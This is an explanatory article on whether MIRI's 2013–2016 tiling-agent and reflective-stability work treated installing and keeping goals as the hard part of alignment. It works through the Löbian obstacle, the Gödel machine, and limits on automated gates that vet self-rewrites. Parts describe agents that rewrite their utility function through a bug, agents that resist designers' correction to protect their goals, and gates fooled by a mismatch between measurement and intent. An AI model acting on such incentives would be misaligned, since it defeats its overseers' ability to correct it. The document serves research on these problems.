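# Reflective stability and tiling agents: did MIRI's early research already treat installing and keeping a goal as the hard part of alignment?

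## What is the dispute about MIRI's early work on stable goals?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. Between 2013 and 2016, its researchers worked on how an AI system that rewrites its own program or builds other systems could be confident that what it builds will pursue the same goal. They used *tiling agent* to mean an agent whose own decision rule approves building successors much like itself, in an unbroken series. A feature has *reflective stability* if an agent able to rewrite itself would choose to keep it.

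In *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The dispute is about whether MIRI's early work treated "reliably pursues" or "beneficial" as the harder part. Leading figures at MIRI now say that most of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to aim at anything at all, and that they have long thought so. Critics remember the early work differently. The answer affects how much MIRI's forecasts should change now that language models follow instructions and judge everyday moral questions fairly well.

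Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and his idea of "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals are good for humanity, shaped its early work. He wrote the central paper on tiling agents with Marcello Herreshoff. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is the primary author of most of the institute's technical agenda from those years, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. He led MIRI until 2023 and then became president. Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician who signed the early papers as Benja, joined the research team in 2014 and studies agents that reason about future versions of themselves. Rob Bensinger joined in 2013 and works on communications. Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and Bensinger were all still on the staff list in MIRI's *Team* in 2026. The people who now describe what MIRI used to think are mostly the people who wrote the papers, so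 they know the work well but also have a stake in the dispute.

### Agents, goals and proofs

In this literature, an *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. An agent's *goal* is the state of the world that its choices work towards. Neither word implies feeling or consciousness. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in the sense that it picks moves that lead to checkmate.

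Some goals are conditions that the world either meets or doesn't. Others can be met to different degrees, and researchers represent these with a *utility function* U, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to can then rank each action a by its expected utility, the sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. Suppose a paved road has a utility of 10, a dirt track 6 and no road 0. A plan that is certain to produce a track has an expected utility of 6, and a plan with an even chance of a paved road or no road has an expected utility of 5, so the agent builds the track.

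MIRI's researchers treated self-modification as a case of building a *successor*, an agent that another agent makes. An agent that rewrites its program writes a new program and lets it run in place of the old one. No matter which computer the new program runs on, the agent must first decide whether something that chooses in this new way will serve its present goal. It is less clear whether ordinary learning counts as self-modification. Readers who commented on the June 2013 draft of the tiling paper argued about a calculator, which changes its memory with every key press but never changes its rules for adding.

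The agents in that paper act on proofs, so we also need a few terms from logic. A *formal theory* is a fixed set of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements, all in a language so exact that a machine can check each step. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is the usual example. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true.

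Soundness, which means that everything a theory proves is true, is a stronger property than consistency. A sound theory must be consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements. This matters when an agent hands its work to a successor. If the successor's theory is consistent but unsound, the successor may prove that a bridge will hold when it will not, and build it. The first agent would like to establish in advance that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is an obstacle because it shows that no consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own soundness.

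### Choosing, installing and keeping a goal

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) gives the example of a builder who wants a road to a city and makes a creature that wants the road too. The builder has three jobs. *Choosing* a goal means deciding what the creature should pursue. *Installing* a goal means making a creature that actually pursues the chosen goal. *Keeping* a goal means ensuring that the creature's later versions, and any helpers it makes, still pursue it. With some added detail, the example shows that each job can fail while the other two succeed.

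Suppose the builder chooses the wrong goal. The city has an epidemic, and the builder's own town needs fewer visitors. The creature wants the road exactly as its maker did, and so does every helper it makes. The road opens on time and the town falls ill, even though the engineering was faultless.

Or the road is a good goal, but the creature ends up wanting something that merely accompanied road-building in the workshop, such as the sight of fresh gravel, so it spreads gravel over the fields. Its ability to make helpers that share its wants works perfectly, which makes matters worse, because each new helper also wants gravel and none has any reason to let the builder correct it.

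In the remaining case, the builder chooses a good goal and succeeds in making a creature that wants the road. The creature then makes a faster helper to do the digging but misjudges the design, so the goal is lost between the two agents and the helper wants deep trenches instead.

The tiling papers are about this last danger. In *Tiling agents theory* (2016), Yudkowsky defined their subject as self-modifying agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like repeating tiles on a plane. According to the 2013 abstract, the similarity includes the successors' goals.

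Much of the later dispute concerns a kind of failure that is hard to classify as either choosing or installing. Suppose the builder wants a road to the city that spares the villages along the way, but writes down only "a road to the city" and makes a creature that wants exactly that. The creature bulldozes the villages. The builder's intention was good, but the creature does not pursue the intended goal, so installing failed, and it failed when the builder wrote the goal down. Installing therefore includes both putting the goal into an exact form and making that form govern what the creature does. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, draws the same distinction. Someone may fail to do what you intended because your instructions did not capture it, or because they do not want to obey instructions that did.

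Yudkowsky himself had drawn a similar map eight years before the tiling paper. Its central notion is an *invariant*, a property that stays the same through every change an AI makes to itself. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, divided Friendly AI into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants such that one can prove a self-improving system stays within them.
2. Given an invariant, design a system that proves of itself that it follows it.
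3. Devise a framework, with formal checking, for translating a human intention into an invariant.
4. "Intend something good."

The last item is choosing the goal, and translating an intention into an invariant is the half of installing that consists of writing the goal down. The other half, getting the system to acquire the goal, is not a separate item. A system that provably follows a given invariant has acquired the goal and will also keep it, so the list combines acquiring and keeping, which is natural if one imagines programmers writing the goal into the code. Yudkowsky also noted that the class of invariants has to be rich enough to express whatever the translation produces. For example, a method that can preserve only goals about counting bricks would not help a builder who wants a road.

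More recent writers often use a two-way split. In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, "aimability" means creating AI systems that do what their creators or users intend, good or bad, and "goalcraft" means creating goals for them that lead to the best outcomes. Goalcraft is close to choosing a goal, while aimability covers both installing and keeping one. Such a broad term is convenient in everyday discussion, but it can mislead in a historical one, because a 2013 paper about keeping a goal will look like early work on aimability even if it doesn't address how the goal got into the agent.

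### The question and the evidence

In MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), Soares wrote that he had "long said" most of the problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, rather than working out what to point it at. The dispute is whether the papers of 2013 to 2016 already express this view. They may do so for keeping a goal but not for installing one, or the answer may differ by author. The papers may also be compatible with the later view without expressing it.

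The most natural place to look is the assumptions in the texts. If a theorem begins with an agent that already has a goal, MIRI's researchers were not studying how to give it one there, though they may still have thought that task very hard. When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 draft, he warned that its content is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He defended the simplification with a comparison to chess, arguing that a person who cannot say how to play perfectly even with infinite computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of writing a practical program. By the same reasoning, a ready-made goal might be one more simplification, like unlimited computing power, and be little evidence of how hard it is to give an agent a goal.

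Lists of unsolved problems are more explicit, because a reader can check whether they mention installing a goal and in what words. Soares and Fallenstein opened the 2014 agenda with three challenges: creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, formally specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. But a problem's position on a list is a poor guide to its difficulty, and "reliably pursue the goals it is given" could refer to installing a goal, keeping it, or both.

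Counts of papers and workshops show where MIRI's effort went, but not necessarily which problem it thought was hardest. Six supporting papers accompanied the 2014 agenda, including one on reliable reasoning in self-improving agents and one on learning values. The agenda's stated subject was research "that is tractable today", and a group that thought a problem was crucial but hopeless for now would have written few papers on it.

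The last and most direct kind of evidence is what MIRI's researchers called hard at the time, but such remarks are scarce and sometimes imprecise. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), for example, says that programmers cannot just give an AI human goals before it improves itself beyond control because "it is difficult to specify what we want". In the road example, that could mean that the builder does not know what to want, or that the builder knows but cannot write it down. A remark from the period also deserves more weight than even a sincere recollection from 2023, because the person making it did not yet know which reading would later be convenient.

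The documents span two decades. In 2004 Yudkowsky judged that maintaining a well-specified invariant in a self-modifying goal system was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was designing a framework for an invariant that would not wipe out humanity. His four-part list followed in January 2005. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008, he hoped for an AI whose values would be guaranteed to survive a billion successive self-modifications, but insisted that its makers must not simply load it with their own favourite ideas. The institute took the name MIRI in January 2013. Yudkowsky posted the draft of the tiling paper that June, and the full version is dated October. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda came out in December 2014. In July 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on advanced machine learning, to run alongside it, and retitled the older one "Agent Foundations"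 for publication by Springer in 2017. Soares published his statement about aiming cognition in February 2023, and Barnett challenged MIRI's account of its own past that October. By then the institute was turning towards policy and public communication. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

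## Why was a self-improving AI expected to have trouble keeping its goal?

One simple argument is that a self-improving AI would have no trouble keeping its goal. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself judges its options by its current goal. Pursuing a different goal usually looks bad by that standard, so the agent rejects a rewrite that would change its goal.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of kilometres of road it builds. If it leaves its program alone, it will build 100. One possible rewrite would make it dig faster and keep its goal, so it would build 150. Another would make it equally fast but change its goal to spreading gravel on fields, so it would build 5 kilometres of road and cover 10,000 fields. The agent judges these options by its current goal, so it scores them at 100, 150 and 5 and picks the faster digging. It would rate the 10,000 fields very highly only after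 the gravel rewrite.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which described tendencies he expected in advanced AI systems of any design unless their makers explicitly counteracted them. One was that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist changed its goal to burning them, it would work against everything it had wanted.

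Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. The function might also take up so much memory that the agent would benefit from deleting rarely used parts. Finally, an agent might gain by adopting a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms itself, and showing this desire to its rivals to deter them. He thought the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting.

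Later writers call this incentive *goal-content integrity* and apply it only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Subgoals can change freely. For example, a road builder that wants a ferry will stop wanting it when it learns of a bridge.

### Which agents keep their utility function

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. Their work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI supported.

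In the model, the agent makes two choices at each time step: an action in the world and the *policy* it will follow next. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. It can make any rewrite that the model has a name for at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real agent could do. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, utility one step ahead counts 0.9 times as much as utility now, and utility two steps ahead counts 0.81 times as much. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

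The three kinds of agent differ in how they score a plan that includes a rewrite.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that the agent expects to follow later | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either present or future | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful rewrites |

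Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent with a chess player that sends its moves through a text interface. Its designer rewards it for winning. But the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers that it can send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Because a hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then, this plan earns 10 points whatever happens on the board, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no plan can earn more. After the change, the agent may care only about staying switched on so that nobody can change it back.

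An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy would always choose its actions. Rewriting itself therefore makes no difference to the score it calculates, so it may damage its own circuits out of indifference.

The realistic agent makes neither mistake. It values an action as follows:

value of an action = expected [present utility function's score for the next step + γ × value of what the new policy would do afterwards]

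The second term also uses the present utility function. A realistic chess player would not send the command, because its later self would have no reason to win.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof considers a new policy that would act badly after some observation. Every observation has a positive probability in the model, so adopting this policy has a lower expected value than keeping the first one, and an optimal agent would not adopt it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still make changes that only speed up its calculations. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, since a later policy may contain foolish instructions for situations that never arise.

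Bill Hibbard had already proved a weaker result. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent never changes its utility function if it rewrites itself only when that strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues dropped the requirement of a strict increase and showed that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily will make only harmless changes.

The theorem is about keeping a goal and assumes that the goal has already been installed. It measures performance by the agent's first utility function, on the tacit assumption that this function captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, a realistic agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct it. Similarly, an agent whose utility function changes as it learns about human values will want to stop learning and keep its current function. Mistakes in installing a goal therefore last longer in an agent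 that is better at keeping it.

More recent work suggests that resistance to correction is not inevitable. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to convert any goal that places no value on its own preservation into a goal that accepts updates. If the environment's response to the agent's goal meets a certain condition, an agent with the converted goal can otherwise act just as it would have with the original. Designers may therefore be able to remove the incentive for goal preservation that comes with ordinary goals, but they would still have to get the converted goal into the agent.

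### Why wanting to keep a goal is not enough

The theorem assumes that the realistic agent knows how each rewrite will affect its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues called relaxing this assumption an important next step. Without the assumption, the argument for goal preservation is much weaker.

Suppose the road builder considers another rewrite. If it works, the agent will build 150 kilometres, but with probability p it garbles the goal and the agent will build only 5. The expected length is 150 − 145p, which is more than the 100 kilometres it would build without the rewrite whenever p is below about 0.34. An agent that cares only about roads would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of no longer caring about them. That is the right decision if its estimate of p is accurate, but if it thinks p is 1 per cent and the truth is 50 per cent, it will give up a certain 100 kilometres for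 an expected 77.5.

Even a small risk of losing the goal in each rewrite becomes large over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 1 per cent chance of garbling the goal, the goal's chance of surviving 100 rewrites is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For the goal to have the same chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the number Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008, the risk per rewrite would have to be one in a billion.

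In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft of the tiling paper, Yudkowsky said he worked with proofs so that each rewrite would not add a significant independent chance of catastrophe. Testing a new version on sample problems leaves that risk, which is especially serious when the rewrite affects how the program represents or interprets its goals. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if they are true, the thousandth proved rewrite is as safe as the first. He also thought that early self-modification would mostly happen inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for proofs to apply.

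Even an agent that predicts perfectly can go wrong if it chooses slightly badly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the model of Everitt and colleagues, but lets the agent's initial plan fall short of the best one by up to ε in discounted utility. In the worst case, the agent's loss at step t grows to ε/γ^(t−1), where γ is the discount factor, until it reaches the maximum possible loss. This can happen because a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent makes its initial plan, so a large loss far enough in the future counts as a tiny error. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, an agent that starts within 1 per cent of the maximum utility of 10 can have become as bad as possible by step 45. If it could not rewrite itself and its one policy were within 0.1 of the best in every situation, its loss would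 never exceed 0.1.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth when the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong information. If its utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however often it rewrites itself. With an error of 0.01 and the same γ, that is 0.2 out of 10. So in this model a small error in installing the goal stays small, while a small error in choosing rewrites can grow exponentially. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. The result also matters only to people who care more about the distant future than the agent does. But it undermines the natural reading of the 2016 theorem, that a nearly rational agent would nearly keep its goal.

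Work from the past two years has looked at how to check a rewrite before accepting it. Developers usually test a new version of a learning system on data held back from training. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), a better score on such a test is not enough to make a rewrite safe if the agent can keep enlarging the range of programs it chooses from. With enough candidates, some will do well by luck, so the range has to stay limited relative to the amount of data.

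Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved a more general limit. They define a *gate* as an automated check that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed program. No gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Suppose a program fails at some task, and its proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code. The replacement is written to fail at the task if the gate accepts it and succeed if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the gate or hiding its code from whoever proposes the rewrites does not remove the limit.

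A real gate gives each test a time limit, which defeats the trick because a replacement that has to run the whole gate cannot finish in time. But Moser and colleagues found another problem that doesn't depend on the trick. A program might solve ten tasks correctly but exceed the time limit on all of them, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes it fast at one task and makes it fail at another. The measured score rises each time, so the gate accepts the update. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Nobody has changed the program's goal. The loss comes entirely from the difference between what the gate measures and what its designers care about. Occasionally re-testing with a longer time limit would reveal it.

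### The Gödel machine

In 2003, a decade before the tiling paper, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the *Gödel machine*, an agent that uses proofs to decide whether to rewrite its own code. It has initial software for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the axioms that the search starts from. They describe the machine's hardware, environment, initial state, rewards and costs, and utility function, and they include rules for reasoning about uncertainty and manipulating strings of symbols.

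The proof searcher looks for a proof that running a particular rewriting program immediately would give a higher expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine runs the program, which can alter any part of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

The design is ambitious because it requires the machine to compare switching now with continuing to search. Suppose that switching today would lead to 120 kilometres of road, while searching for longer would lead to a better rewrite and 150 kilometres. Then it is false that switching today is better, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, meaning that no alternative the searcher might have found later would have had a higher expected utility. This conclusion depends on the axioms being true, and it does not imply that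 the machine will ever find a proof that justifies a rewrite.

The Gödel machine also turns Omohundro's argument into a mechanism. It can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is useful by the standard of the current one. This is a proposal for keeping a goal, and the designers still have to install the first one by providing a utility function in exact form. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, which adapts the design, treats both the axioms and the utility function as data that someone supplies from outside.

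Moser and colleagues showed that, for their simple measure of success, any rule that accepts a new program only when it is proven better will miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new program is better may require proving that the old one runs forever without producing an answer, and no sound proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

The 2013 tiling paper acknowledges the Gödel machine as its forerunner, although Yudkowsky thought the machine's rule for replacing one program with another was underspecified. The paper and the Gödel machine share the idea that an agent should approve changes to itself by reasoning about their consequences rather than by trying them out.

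### How Yudkowsky's estimate changed

Yudkowsky was writing about stable goals before the Gödel machine. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) divided the subject into content, or getting particular decisions right; acquisition, or an AI's ability to learn what Friendliness is; and structure, or whether it wants to learn. Acquisition and structure are largely about installing a goal, so his work dealt with that problem from the start. The Alignment Forum's summary of the book describes its subject as the design of friendly goal systems rather than the content of their goals.

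At that time he did not expect a well-designed AI to turn against its goal. In *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction to the same ideas, he dismissed attempts to force Friendliness on a resisting AI, because he thought hostility would not arise by itself in the way people usually imagined. He also thought that if it did arise, defences would be too late: "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

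But Yudkowsky's 2001 design was meant to keep the AI willing to have its goals corrected, a deeper kind of stability than preserving a fixed list of goals. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, an ordinary goal system can correct its subgoals as it learns more, whereas a "structurally Friendly" one can also overcome its programmers' mistakes about its highest goals and even their underlying philosophy. The realistic agent of 2016 does nearly the opposite, protecting its first utility function whether or not the designers got it right.

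Three years later, in 2004, he proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought further, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. That year he also ranked three requirements for Friendly AI by difficulty, in a list quoted in the forum essay *Troubles with CEV Part1*. He considered maintaining an invariant comparatively easy, choosing something nice to do with the AI harder, and designing a safe framework for the invariant hardest.

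The ranking supports part of what MIRI's leaders later said about their views. Yudkowsky already believed that choosing a goal was not the hardest problem, and wrote in the same document that defining Friendliness was *a* life-or-death problem but not *the* one. He described the hard part as finding a form in which people could safely express a goal, which is the writing-down half of installing it, rather than getting a machine to pursue an arbitrary goal already written down. He also held these views loosely. He told readers that the text should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that it had taken two days.

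In 2008 Yudkowsky divided the dangers differently, into *technical failure*, in which an AI does not work as its builders think it does, and *philosophical failure*, in which they build what they intended but it was the wrong thing to build. One of his examples of technical failure was a story about a neural network trained to tell photographs with camouflaged tanks from photographs without them. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report of the incident, but he noted that such failures are a major practical concern with neural networks. The network never had the right aim, so the story is about installing a goal rather than keeping one. But an AI that loses its goal in a rewrite also fails to work as its builders expect. Technical failure therefore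 covers both problems, and we cannot tell from the 2008 division which he thought was harder.

By then the institute's definition of Friendly AI included the requirement that the AI's benevolent motivations reliably survive self-improvement. In a 2011 talk on open problems in Friendly AI, Yudkowsky presented self-modification as a problem that nobody knew how to solve, even in theory. So at some point between 2004 and 2011 he had come to think that keeping a goal was harder than he had thought before. In the 2013 announcement he went further and argued that anyone who could not solve even the simplified problems in the tiling paper must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI.

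He had changed his view of one problem, but this does not show that he had come to regard keeping a goal as harder than installing one. In 2004 he had considered keeping a goal the easiest of his three problems. A difficulty in logic changed that ranking. An agent that relies on proof seems unable to trust a successor that reasons with the same axioms.

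## What is the Löbian obstacle?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*, after Löb's theorem. An agent that acts only on proofs can check that its successor will also act only on proofs. But if both use the same axioms, the agent cannot infer that an action is safe from the fact that its successor has proved it safe, so it has no proof that building the successor is safe.

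A small task illustrates the problem. A computer has two registers, which are storage cells for numbers. An agent earns $20 if the registers end up holding numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, earns nothing if it leaves them unchanged, and loses $1,000 for any other result. The answer is 2 and 6. Guessing is a bad idea because a guess makes money on average only if it is more than 98 per cent likely to be right.

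The agent facing this task is called A1. Instead of solving the problem itself, it considers building a successor, A0, to solve it.

### Proving a statement and proving that a proof exists

The notation T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the statement φ. This is a claim about T, made from outside it. A1 has to reason about what A0 will prove, so it also needs a way to use T's own language to express facts about proofs.

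Logicians give every formula and every proof a code number so that statements about proofs can be written as statements about numbers. A mechanical check can settle whether a given number codes a valid proof of φ in the theory T, and arithmetic can express any such check. The formula □φ abbreviates the arithmetical statement "there is a number that codes a proof of φ in T". When more than one theory is involved, a subscript shows which theory the proof is in, as in □_T φ.

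Let φ be "2 × 6 = 12". T proves φ, because the multiplication amounts to a proof. T also proves □φ, because it can verify the code number of that proof. The formula □φ → φ means that if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true. The list of these formulas for every φ is the *soundness schema* for T. People who believe that T is sound accept every formula on the list, but T may not be able to prove them all.

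Yudkowsky explained in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that he and Herreshoff chose first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not" and "for every", because many tools of this kind already exist for it.

### What the parent can learn from the successor's design

Let G be the statement that the registers hold two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. We can call an action *safe* if it either makes G true or leaves the registers untouched, so that it never leads to the penalty. Safe(b) is the statement that the action b is safe. A0 can act at most once, and its program follows one rule:

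A0 does b only if it has found a proof in T of Safe(b).

A1 follows the same rule, so before it builds A0, it needs a proof in T that building A0 is safe.

T includes a description of A0's program, and A1 can learn two useful facts from it about what will happen if it builds A0:

1. If A0 does nothing, the registers stay untouched.
2. For every action b, if A0 does b, then □Safe(b).

To establish the second fact, A1 doesn't need to know which numbers A0 will write. It only needs to see that A0's program sends nothing to the registers until a proof checker has accepted a proof. What A1 would like to prove next is:

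3. For every action b, if A0 does b, then Safe(b).

Facts 1 and 3 would finish the job. Whether A0 acted or not, the result would be $20 or $0, so building A0 would be safe. To get from 2 to 3, A1 needs one more premise:

4. For every action b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).

A1 cannot take this step. The premise belongs to the soundness schema for T, and it looks harmless because A1 already acts on T's theorems. If A1 found a proof in T that writing 2 and 6 is safe, it would write them. It would also accept such a proof from A0, because it could check every line, so the problem arises only with proofs that A1 has not seen.

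A1 cannot get premise 4 by searching for A0's proof. If T is sound and proves that some statement has a proof, a long enough search will find that proof. But fact 2 does not establish that any particular action has a proof. It is a conditional that covers every action A0 might take, including writing 3 and 5, so A1 needs premise 4 for unsafe actions as well as safe ones.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same gap in a slightly different design. The agent has a default action and departs from it only when it can prove that an alternative has at least as high an expected utility. People can easily justify this design. The agent takes either the default action or one that T proves is at least as good, and since we believe what T proves, we conclude that the agent does at least as well as the default.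 Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to justify a successor of the same design by the same argument. It cannot, because the argument relies on our belief that T is sound.

### Löb's theorem

Premise 4 fails because of the following theorem, which holds for any theory T that has a mechanically checkable list of axioms and includes enough arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic:

If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

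T can prove "if A has a proof in T, then A is true" only when T can already prove A. T can prove this conditional for the claim that writing 2 and 6 is safe, but only because it can prove that claim directly. So A1 can rely on A0's proof only when A1 could prove the same claim itself.

The theorem answered a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Henkin considered a sentence H that T proves equivalent to its own provability (T ⊢ H ↔ □H), and asked whether T proves H. By Löb's theorem it does, because the equivalence includes □H → H.

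The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces Löb's theorem with a mock proof that Santa Claus is real. The proof uses a sentence S, which reads "if S is true, Santa Claus is real". Suppose S is true. Then what S states is the case, and since we supposed S is true, Santa Claus is real. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus is real. That is what S states, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus is real.

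The mock proof depends on the word "true", which the language of arithmetic cannot express for its own sentences. Löb's proof uses "provable" instead, which arithmetic can express. Provability does not guarantee truth, so the argument fails unless T also proves □A → A, which the theorem assumes.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- **P1.** If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. When a proof exists, T can verify it.
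- **P2.** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If we put a proof of A → B and a proof of A end to end and add B as a last line, we have a proof of B.
- **P3.** T ⊢ □A → □□A. This is P1 carried out inside T, and writing it out in full takes about a dozen pages.

It also uses the *diagonal lemma*, Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma provides a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Everything in the middle column below is a theorem of T.

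| Line | T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → A) | The diagonal lemma provides a sentence S equivalent to "if S has a proof, then A". |
| 2 | S → (□S → A) | This is one half of line 1. |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → A)) | T has proved line 2, so by P1 it proves that line 2 has a proof. |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → A) | By P2, a proof of S and the proof of line 2 would together give a proof of □S → A. |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □A) | By P2 again, adding a proof of □S would give a proof of A. |
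| 6 | □S → □□S | By P3, if S has a proof, then □S has one too. |
| 7 | □S → □A | Line 6 supplies what line 5 was waiting for, so a proof of S would lead to a proof of A. |
| 8 | □A → A | This is the assumption of the theorem. |
| 9 | □S → A | Lines 7 and 8 form a chain. |
| 10 | S | Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so S follows. |
| 11 | □S | T has just proved S, so P1 applies. |
| 12 | A | Line 11 satisfies the condition in line 9. |

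The first seven lines hold for any statement A, true or false. Only line 8 depends on T's ability to show that its own proofs are sound, and four more steps lead from there to A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let A be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. T's consistency is the statement ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of a contradiction in T". Since "not X" is equivalent to "X implies a contradiction", ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proves its own consistency, it therefore proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥, which means T is inconsistent.

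Even the register task runs into this limit. Since 3 × 5 = 15, T can prove that writing 3 and 5 is not safe, so premise 4 for this action amounts to the claim that T has no proof that it is safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if T fails to prove any statement, T is consistent. Proving premise 4 would therefore mean proving T's consistency, which a consistent T cannot do. A1 can work out that 3 × 5 is 15, but it cannot rule out that A0 will also find a proof that it is 12.

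A1 could avoid the problem here by building a simpler machine that checks two candidate numbers and writes them only if their sum is 8 and their product is 12. A1 can prove that this machine is safe because its rule refers to sums and products rather than proofs. But a fixed calculation is enough only for tasks that its designer anticipated. A successor that must handle new kinds of problems, including whether to build successors of its own, needs a more general rule, and these agents use "act on what you can prove."

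### Why A1 cannot take its own soundness as an axiom

Someone who believes T is sound might add the missing premise. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema. An agent using this theory could prove premise 4 in one line.

By Löb's theorem, however, this theory proves every statement, since it has □A → A for every A. Fallenstein and Soares showed that their agent would therefore prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default action. In the register task, where the default is to leave the registers alone and earn nothing, the agent would have a proof that writing 3 and 5 is at least as good, and might write them and pay $1,000.

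They also gave an informal version of the problem, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. If it trusts its later self completely, it can reason that at the next step it will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

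This story does not depend on the details of formal logic, so Fallenstein and Soares thought the problem was not just a quirk of their model. The obstacle also has a benefit here, because an agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot prove that its later self will press the button, and so it presses the button itself. Any way round the obstacle has to let an agent trust its successors without letting it put things off for ever.

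### Successors with weaker theories

A1 can still trust a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T+1 be the theory T together with the soundness schema for T. If A1 uses T+1 and A0 uses T, premise 4 is one of A1's axioms, so A1 can prove that building A0 is safe. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because T+1 includes the soundness schema for T but not for T+1 itself.

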